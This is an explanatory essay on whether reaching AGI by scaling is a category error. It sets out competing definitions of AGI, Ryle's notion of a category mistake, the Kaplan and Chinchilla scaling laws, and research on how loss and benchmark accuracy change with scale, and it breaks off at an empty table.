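# The claim that AGI through scaling is a category error, and the evidence from scaling laws

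## The scaling thesis and what a category error is

The scaling thesis is the claim that scaling up roughly today's methods, with more compute, more data and larger models, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Researchers and executives at several leading AI companies defend versions of it. Some critics treat the thesis as an ordinary forecast and think the evidence is against it. Others call it a category error. They argue that its defenders mistake what kind of thing intelligence is, and that no amount of further scaling could therefore make the thesis true. These objections need different replies, but people on both sides often confuse them.

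### The vocabulary of scaling

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss is the average error of these predictions.

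Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In pretraining it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute can build a larger model, train it on more text, or both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on something like a billion words. Developers now use trillions of tokens, and Amodei conceded that no human sees that much language.

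Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores, whereas pretraining uses text. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, while guessing either none or two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins might be biased, the player has to learn from the results whether they are and change policy accordingly. For a language model, the game may be solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing software that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

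Developers can also use more compute after training ends. Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer, for instance when it writes out a long chain of reasoning or tries a problem fifty times and keeps the best attempt. To measure the effect of scaling, whether in training or at inference, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A downstream task is any task other than predicting text, such as repairing a program.

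### Three definitions of AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", and some AI researchers objected, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Much of the disagreement was about what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that current systems still lack faculties that others require. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that the first large language models already qualified, because they were general even though they were not yet very capable. On that definition the scaling thesis would already be confirmed, so most people arguing about it presumably mean something else by AGI.

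The most commercially important definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates to 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition depends on how well it does people's jobs, regardless of how it does the work or whether its abilities resemble ours.

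Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs and software alike. Informally, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as the coin game does. The formal version adds up the agent's results over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1:

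Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. No general procedure can compute K, so nobody can calculate a model's score directly. The weights are also open to dispute, and changing them could reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

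*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10% in mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4%, but both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of scaling, is one of the paper's 33 authors. In August 2026 the project page still listed only these two models, which newer ones have overtaken.

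A system can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a system outperforms people at most paid work but retains nothing between jobs except the notes it writes for itself. It would satisfy OpenAI's charter, but it could lose the whole 10% for memory storage and fall short of AGI on the psychological definition. Conversely, a system with a perfect psychological score might fail the charter's test, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialist know-how and physical skill, and say they are measuring human-level rather than "economy-level" AI. Legg and Hutter's formula would give each system a number but wouldn't determine whether it is AGI, because the formula has no threshold.

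Hendrycks and colleagues test for particular abilities, partly because a system might pass broader tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. Legg and Hutter instead treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including ones that no human has.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against different definitions of AGI. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under psychological definitions or those based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more a demonstration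 than a finding. It suggests that some disputes about AGI would continue even if everyone agreed on what the systems can do.

### From "The Bitter Lesson" to a dated forecast

Histories of the scaling thesis usually start with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods and then neural networks displaced systems that specialists had built around vocal tracts and edge detectors. Sutton argues that because computation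 keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it keep improving, while built-in human knowledge helps at first and then becomes an obstacle.

That is an argument about which methods to bet on, a much more limited claim than the scaling thesis. Sutton named search and learning as the methods that scale. He did not mention language models or AGI, and his four histories don't imply that predicting text is the kind of learning that leads to AGI. Sutton himself is sceptical of language models, as Patel reminded Amodei.

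Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, claimed in May 2022 that scaling would lead to AGI. DeepMind had just presented Gato, a single network that could carry out many different kinds of task, and a columnist had doubted that it led anywhere. De Freitas replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web reproduced the post in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*. He thought the remaining work was to make the models bigger, safer, more compute-efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more modalities (such as images and sound) and innovative data.

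In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this idea to forecast that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He measured AI's progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in factors of ten and projected a similar advance over the following years. He added together growth in physical compute and improvements in algorithms, which let developers get more from the same hardware. He also included a looser category he called "unhobbling", for techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use that release abilities a model already has.

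Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is one of the people most closely associated with scaling. He dated the "age of scaling" to 2020–2025 and expected a new age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

### Two readings of the thesis

Critics often understand the scaling thesis more narrowly than these advocates do. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, describes his target as the idea that the industry could reach AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that do the computing). He treats the extra compute that newer models spend on reasoning separately, as something companies turned to once the original plan stopped yielding gains. This pretraining-only reading limits the thesis to larger models and more text.

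Amodei reads the thesis differently. He told Patel that he wrote down his hypothesis in 2017, before Sutton's essay, and that it was never specifically about language models. He listed seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Next-token prediction is one such objective, and reinforcement learning is another. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he said. On this reading, the thesis covers reinforcement learning, inference compute and tools as well as pretraining.

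Marcus can therefore treat a reasoning model as an admission that scaling failed, while Amodei counts the same model as scaling. Both readings have weaknesses. The pretraining-only reading is clear and easy to test, but it fits the advocates' own words poorly. When Marcus quotes de Freitas's post, he stops at "compute efficient [etc]" and leaves out the memory, modalities and innovative data. Elsewhere Marcus defines the thesis more fairly, as the idea that AGI might come from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation".

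The whole-recipe version becomes impossible to refute if every technique that works is added to the recipe after the fact, because the thesis then predicts only that AI research will succeed. But Amodei holds that clever new methods matter very little, so it would count against him if AGI turned out to need one. The words "roughly today's methods" in the definition of the thesis also make it possible to refute, though people will disagree about how much "roughly" can cover.

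### Ryle's visitor

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of these are organised, but the visitor has mistaken it for another thing of the same kind.

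The philosophy blog Notes from the Circus gives a more everyday example. One can ask what a rock weighs and what colour it is, but not what colour its weight is. A more accurate scale would not help answer that question, just as a longer tour would not help Ryle's visitor.

One way to tell the two complaints about scaling apart is to ask what result would change the critic's mind. A critic who claims that language models will never reliably solve unfamiliar mathematics problems is making a forecast, and a model that reliably solves them would refute it. A critic who claims that solving problems, however well and however unfamiliar the problems are, is the wrong kind of thing to count as intelligence is alleging a category error. No score could refute or support that claim, so a critic who relies on it cannot also cite a model's blunders as proof.

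In Ryle's example, the university exists, and it consists of nothing more than the colleges and its other parts, suitably organised. So a category error in the reasoning from compute to AGI would discredit that reasoning but leave open whether large enough systems will be intelligent. Ryle's target was the picture of the mind as a hidden thing behind a person's behaviour. If someone watched a machine do everything an intelligent person does and then asked where the intelligence was, Ryle might well have suspected them of repeating the visitor's mistake.

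### The inference in four steps

Advocates seldom write out the whole path from compute to AGI. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. More compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss brings success on downstream tasks.
3. Success on those tasks shows generalisation, that is, success on cases that differ from the ones in training.
4. Enough generalisation is AGI.

Researchers can measure the first step directly, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did in 2020, and the second with benchmarks. The third is an extrapolation from tested cases to untested ones. The fourth depends partly on which definition of AGI is used. On the whole-recipe reading, the chain can also start without a lower loss on text, because reinforcement learning trains models directly for success on tasks.

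The category-error charge comes in three versions:

- **Skill taken for intelligence.** François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, holds that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, so that a stock of skills, however large, does not show it; this attacks step 3.
- **Performance taken for intelligence.** On this version, at issue in an exchange in *Nature* in 2026, what a system does and whether it is intelligent are separate matters, so that even very broad success would not amount to AGI; this attacks the word "is" in step 4.
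- **Intelligence taken for a quantity.** If intelligence does not come in amounts, then no curve can track it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI cannot be right that it grows with the logarithm of the resources behind a model; this attacks the word "enough" in step 4.

None of the three is about step 1 or step 2. Someone who doubts that compute will keep lowering loss, or that lower loss will keep producing useful abilities, is making a forecast that measurements can prove right or wrong.

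## What scaling laws for loss predict

The argument that more compute will lead to AGI starts with the claim that more compute lowers a model's loss. The evidence for this claim comes from scaling laws, which are equations that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models and use to predict the losses of larger ones. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers depend on these laws to decide beforehand how large to make the model and how much text to train it on, and to estimate its loss.

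The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it gave 99%, the loss is 0.01 nats. Scaling laws use the average loss over a large body of text.

### Fitting a curve

To make a scaling law, researchers train small, cheap models with different numbers of parameters and amounts of text, and record each one's final loss. They fit an equation to the results and use it to predict the loss of a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

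The equations are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, however large the input already is. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling a model's parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95, as long as data and compute weren't limiting performance. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in size would lower the loss by about 40%.

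"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) studied Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute. The ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. The loss also fell on text that differed from the training data, such as books and Wikipedia articles, though it stayed higher than the loss on web text by a roughly constant amount.

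### Two recipes for spending compute

A developer with more compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

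Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss at each budget is lowest at an intermediate size. They fitted a line to the nine best sizes to estimate the best size for larger budgets. All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

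DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The prediction therefore held at almost 200 times the largest compute budget in the valley experiment, which was 3×10^21 FLOP.

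Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier estimate differed from theirs because of its learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and its reliance on very small models. Later work supports only part of that explanation. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the discrepancy to embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a network processes and which Kaplan's team had not counted. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they can be half of the total in a model with 20 million. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.49 if they counted every parameter and 0.74 if they left out the embeddings. Hoffmann's team had reported 0.50, and Kaplan's had reported 0.73.

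Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older law and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla's to three causes: uncounted computation in the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that needed to change with scale. Correcting these brought the results into line with Chinchilla's. Careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. This shows that extrapolation is risky, since choices that seemed harmless in small models had led to misallocated compute budgets for very large ones.

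*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is meant only to minimise training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss, in nats per token.
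- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the amount that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.
- A and a set the size of the penalty for having a finite model, and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for the penalty for finite training data.

The irreducible loss, E, exists because text is partly unpredictable. Many continuations are reasonable after "She opened the door and saw", and even a perfect predictor could only assign each its proper probability. The value of E depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

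The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion parameters and D = 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size penalty is 0.0835 and the data penalty is 0.1632, so the predicted loss is 1.937. Increasing both N and D tenfold reduces the penalties to 0.0382 and 0.0856 and the predicted loss to 1.814. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the tenfold increase in both raises compute about 100 times, from 5.9×10^23 to 5.9×10^25 FLOP.

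A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 6%, but that is half of the loss that any model could remove. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18.5%. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that distance from the lowest achievable loss might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in this distance could significantly improve quality.

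That measure requires knowing the floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants fit the data badly, partly because they had been rounded, especially the exponent b, and partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implied about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

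| Constants | Floor E | Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with both ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.814 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.6934 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | 1.8172 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The published formula gives the larger model a loss of 1.814, slightly below the refitted floor. It therefore predicts a loss that is impossible at any scale under the refitted formula. The floor moves this much because it is extrapolated to infinite size, not observed, and a slightly slower decline in the penalties implies a lower floor. The advice on dividing compute has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance still held.

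### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a theory that would explain their curves the way statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. Bahri and colleagues, including Kaplan, pursued such a theory in *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024). Other researchers have tried to explain the curves by the structure of data or by how networks store it.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) credits one such proposal, the quantisation model, to Michaud and colleagues (2023). The proposal treats what a model learns as separate pieces, or quanta, a few common and most rare. Suppose the model learns the most common pieces first, and the frequency of the k-th piece is proportional to 1/k². After n pieces, the frequencies of the rest add up to an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, so learning ten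 times as many pieces leaves about a tenth of the error. The total error falls smoothly even if the model learns each piece all at once.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the fact that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a space of a few thousand dimensions. It does so by superposition, meaning that the representations overlap and interfere with one another. They varied the amount of overlap in a toy network that compressed a large set of features and then reconstructed them. With little overlap, the network ignored rare features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies also followed one. With strong overlap, the loss was inversely proportional to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the interference between representations shrinks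 in the same proportion.

Four families of open language models matched the strong-overlap case. The result also fits Chinchilla's fitted exponent, a = 0.34. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count N grows with the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width falls as N^(−1/3).

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as the model sees more preceding text, as n^(−γ). The derivation has three steps:

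1. With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect a correlation only where n^(−β) exceeds that noise.
2. The furthest distance at which it can use earlier tokens therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. Putting that distance into the uncertainty formula makes the loss above the floor fall as D^(−γ/(2β)).

The prediction has no free parameters, and it closely matched the losses of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, over the data sizes and context lengths tested. It assumes that a model quickly learns the patterns within its usable distance. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

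These mechanisms could operate together, since Liu's concerns the size of the model and Cagnetta's concerns the amount of data. There may also be others. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) that found power laws even in artificial data with no explicit power-law structure. But if the derivation from text statistics is right, a scaling law describes how fast a certain kind of network learns the regularities of a certain kind of text. Drawing a conclusion about intelligence from that law requires a further argument about what those regularities contain.

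### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

If text has a floor below which loss cannot fall, tasks may have a corresponding limit on success. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for any task:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the input, such as a prompt, and Y is the target output. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If eight answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. A prompt that rules out all but two removes two of those bits, so R* is 2/3. R* is a share of information, not an accuracy rate, and someone choosing between the two remaining answers would be right half the time.

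The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing an input cannot add information about the output, so a larger model cannot raise the ceiling. Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as a relevant document or another medical test. The subjective gap comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as which of two endings makes a better story.

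For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, both gaps are zero and R* is 1. Many programs can meet one specification, so Majumdar treats programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. Similarly, a model asked for a sea story is unlikely to produce one particular reference story, but it might still write an excellent one. The ceiling for writing therefore depends on how broadly one defines a correct output.

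The ceiling is weak evidence against AGI, because it applies to any predictor that has only the input, including a person. People often have more information, as when an employee of ten years knows things about a company that are not in any prompt, but this advantage is part of the resolvable gap, and documents or tools can reduce it. The theorem shows that scale cannot make a model perfectly reliable at everything, but a system with roughly human breadth of ability does not need to be perfectly reliable.

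Majumdar also analyses how errors accumulate in long outputs. If each step carries at least a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, a model completes 1,000 steps successfully at most about 37% of the time. Checking the work along the way can slow the fall in the success rate as steps are added. This is easier for code than for poetry, because a poem's quality depends on the whole poem. The calculation takes the error rate as given, but a better model may have a lower one.

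From further assumptions about the structure of tasks, Majumdar derives a scaling law of his own:

L = max(A/N^a, B/D^b) + H(Y|X)

This formula replaces E with H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the output that remains after seeing the input. It counts only the larger penalty, so performance depends on whichever resource is scarcer. With Chinchilla's published constants, the data penalty is larger, so making the model ten times bigger without adding text would not lower the loss, whereas the original formula predicts a drop of 0.045. If the stock of text is limited, this difference matters for the pretraining-only reading of the scaling thesis.

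Majumdar presents the Chinchilla formula as a special case that applies when the two penalties are balanced. But the sum of two equal penalties is twice their maximum, so the formulas agree there only if their constants differ. The derivation also assumes that errors from limited data behave as they do in kernel ridge regression, a simpler statistical method. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that theories based on such methods offer limited guidance for language models, which learn their own features. The scarcer-resource law is a hypothesis to test against the Chinchilla sum, and its sharpest prediction is for models with very unbalanced amounts of data and parameters.

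### Beyond the fitted range

A formula can fit existing models almost perfectly and still be inaccurate outside the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside in one comparison, and more than six times in another. An alternative formula roughly halved the error inside the range. Far outside it, the alternative was hardly better than Chinchilla when fitted to the full set of training runs, but much better when fitted to a partial set.

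The original studies also contain reasons for caution. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other, because the law for compute predicted lower losses than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or about 9×10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla used nearly that much compute in 2022, two years after that scale had seemed remote. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve where their method assumed a straight line, and they had only two large models to compare, Chinchilla and Gopher.

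Even an accurate forecast of loss would not specify what a model can do. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and that a new model gives the correct token a probability of 37% in those cases, up from 5%. Its loss on those tokens falls by two nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.002, far less than the uncertainty in the fitted floor. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide qualitative changes. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher and did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

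## From lower loss to success on tasks

The second step in the argument from compute to AGI is that lower loss brings success on downstream tasks. Kaplan and colleagues left this open in 2020, and researchers have since trained hundreds of models to test it. Some report that accuracy follows smooth laws, much as loss does, while others find that this holds for only a minority of tasks. These results are compatible, but together they support a weaker claim than advocates of scaling often make.

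### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating smaller models' scores. Accuracy typically stays at the level of guessing through several model sizes, then climbs well above it. Such abilities include multi-step reasoning and translation from a handful of examples. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 of them in the list by Wei's team.

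Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps might be an artifact of the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, accuracy and exact match give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When evaluators use a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct token, the same models improve along a predictable curve.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right. If a model has the same probability of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

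| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token, in nats | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

On a test of 100 such questions, a model with a 0.5 probability of getting each token right has a 91% chance of scoring zero. A much worse model would almost certainly score zero too, so the test would hide the improvement from one to the other. Exact-match scoring can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden leap, and a finer measure can reveal improvement in models that seem to have no ability.

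But the leap can still matter in practice, because for some tasks exact match measures what the user needs. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. A model may have become useful for such tasks abruptly, even though Schaeffer shows that the model itself may have changed gradually.

The arithmetic also takes the per-token probabilities as given. Predicting when a model will reach 0.9 requires a scaling law for the tokens in those particular answers, which the average loss on general text does not provide. On multiple-choice tests, the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 20% but that of a wrong one rises from 15% to 30%, the loss on the right answer falls, but the model still chooses wrongly.

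Some jumps remain even under a smoother metric. The 2025 survey notes that Wei's team had considered whether the metrics were partly responsible, but it credits Jacob Steinhardt with evidence of emergence on continuous measures. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

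### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho based their main result on models that other researchers had trained. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed that the average error on a set of tasks falls with the loss L as follows:

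Error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the formula to smaller models. Gadre's team used the formula to predict the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model.

Gadre's team selected the 17 tasks in that average from a pool of 46. They kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on it. This rule left out the tasks on which small models showed little sign of ability, where emergence would matter most. They also warned that errors on individual tasks could be hard to predict.

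Lourie and colleagues examined the 46 tasks one at a time. They plotted performance on each task against the loss, transformed so that a task obeying the expected formula would lie close to a straight line. Eighteen tasks, or 39%, did. They sorted the other 28 into five groups by the shape of the plot:

- **Inverse:** performance got worse as the loss fell.
- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changed direction, for example by falling and then rising.
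- **Trendless:** performance had no clear relation to the loss.
- **Noisy:** performance improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Breakthrough:** performance followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

The 39% is therefore the share of tasks that follow one simple formula. A larger share benefits from scale, because models also improve on the noisy and breakthrough tasks as they grow, though a researcher with only small models would struggle to predict by how much.

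One of the failures was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, which scaled nonmonotonically in Gadre's data. It scaled cleanly when Lourie's team looked at a separate collection of models by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), with up to a billion parameters. Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices, and the two projects also used different prompts and model architectures. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's data but seemed trendless in Magnusson's, only because Magnusson's models covered a narrower range of losses.

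Even the text used to measure the loss can change the conclusion. When Lourie's team compared two training datasets on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one seemed better if they measured the loss on web pages, and the other seemed better if they measured it on computer code. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Knowing this doesn't help forecasters much, because they have to choose a set-up before they know the answer.

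CommonsenseQA was also one of the 17 tasks whose average Gadre's team had predicted so well. An average can be predicted well even when a single task in it is not, because forecast errors on different tasks partly cancel out. If forecasts for 17 tasks were each wrong by about five points, independently of one another, their average would typically be wrong by only 1.2 points.

### Power laws for accuracy

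Researchers at Apple got much better results for individual tasks by controlling the conditions more tightly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with one training recipe and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted this law:

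−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski's team first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

They offered no mechanism for this law, but the ten-token example would produce it. If the loss on the answer's tokens falls as a power of compute towards zero, so does the loss on the whole answer, which is −ln Q. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves that loss. A model that starts with a success rate of 0.1% then reaches 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% over the next four increases. Accuracy barely moves at first and then rises quickly, even though the law is smooth throughout.

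To test the law, the team fitted it to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it into accuracy. The direct law was wrong by 1.5 points and the two-stage methods by 4.4 to 4.7, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second. Ability can therefore follow compute more regularly than predictions made through loss suggest.

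The success depended on several conditions. When fitting the law, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because their results were too erratic. They found that extrapolation became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, accuracy on general questions still improved predictably, but performance on code and mathematics remained at chance.

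Their basic formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows without limit. They offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain faulty questions, but in both versions they choose the curve's shape before fitting it, so advocates of scaling can't cite its upper end as evidence that a model with enough compute would master a task.

### Equal loss and equal ability

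The C4 experiment suggests that loss means different things for models trained on different data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line*, using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training). They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They varied the training data, architecture, tokeniser, model size, context length and optimiser settings to see which changed the relation between the two losses.

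Only the training data changed it substantially. The team trained a Transformer called Llama and a different kind of network called Mamba, each with about 420 million parameters. The table shows the average losses of three of these models after about eight billion tokens of training.

| Model and training data | Loss on general text | Loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|
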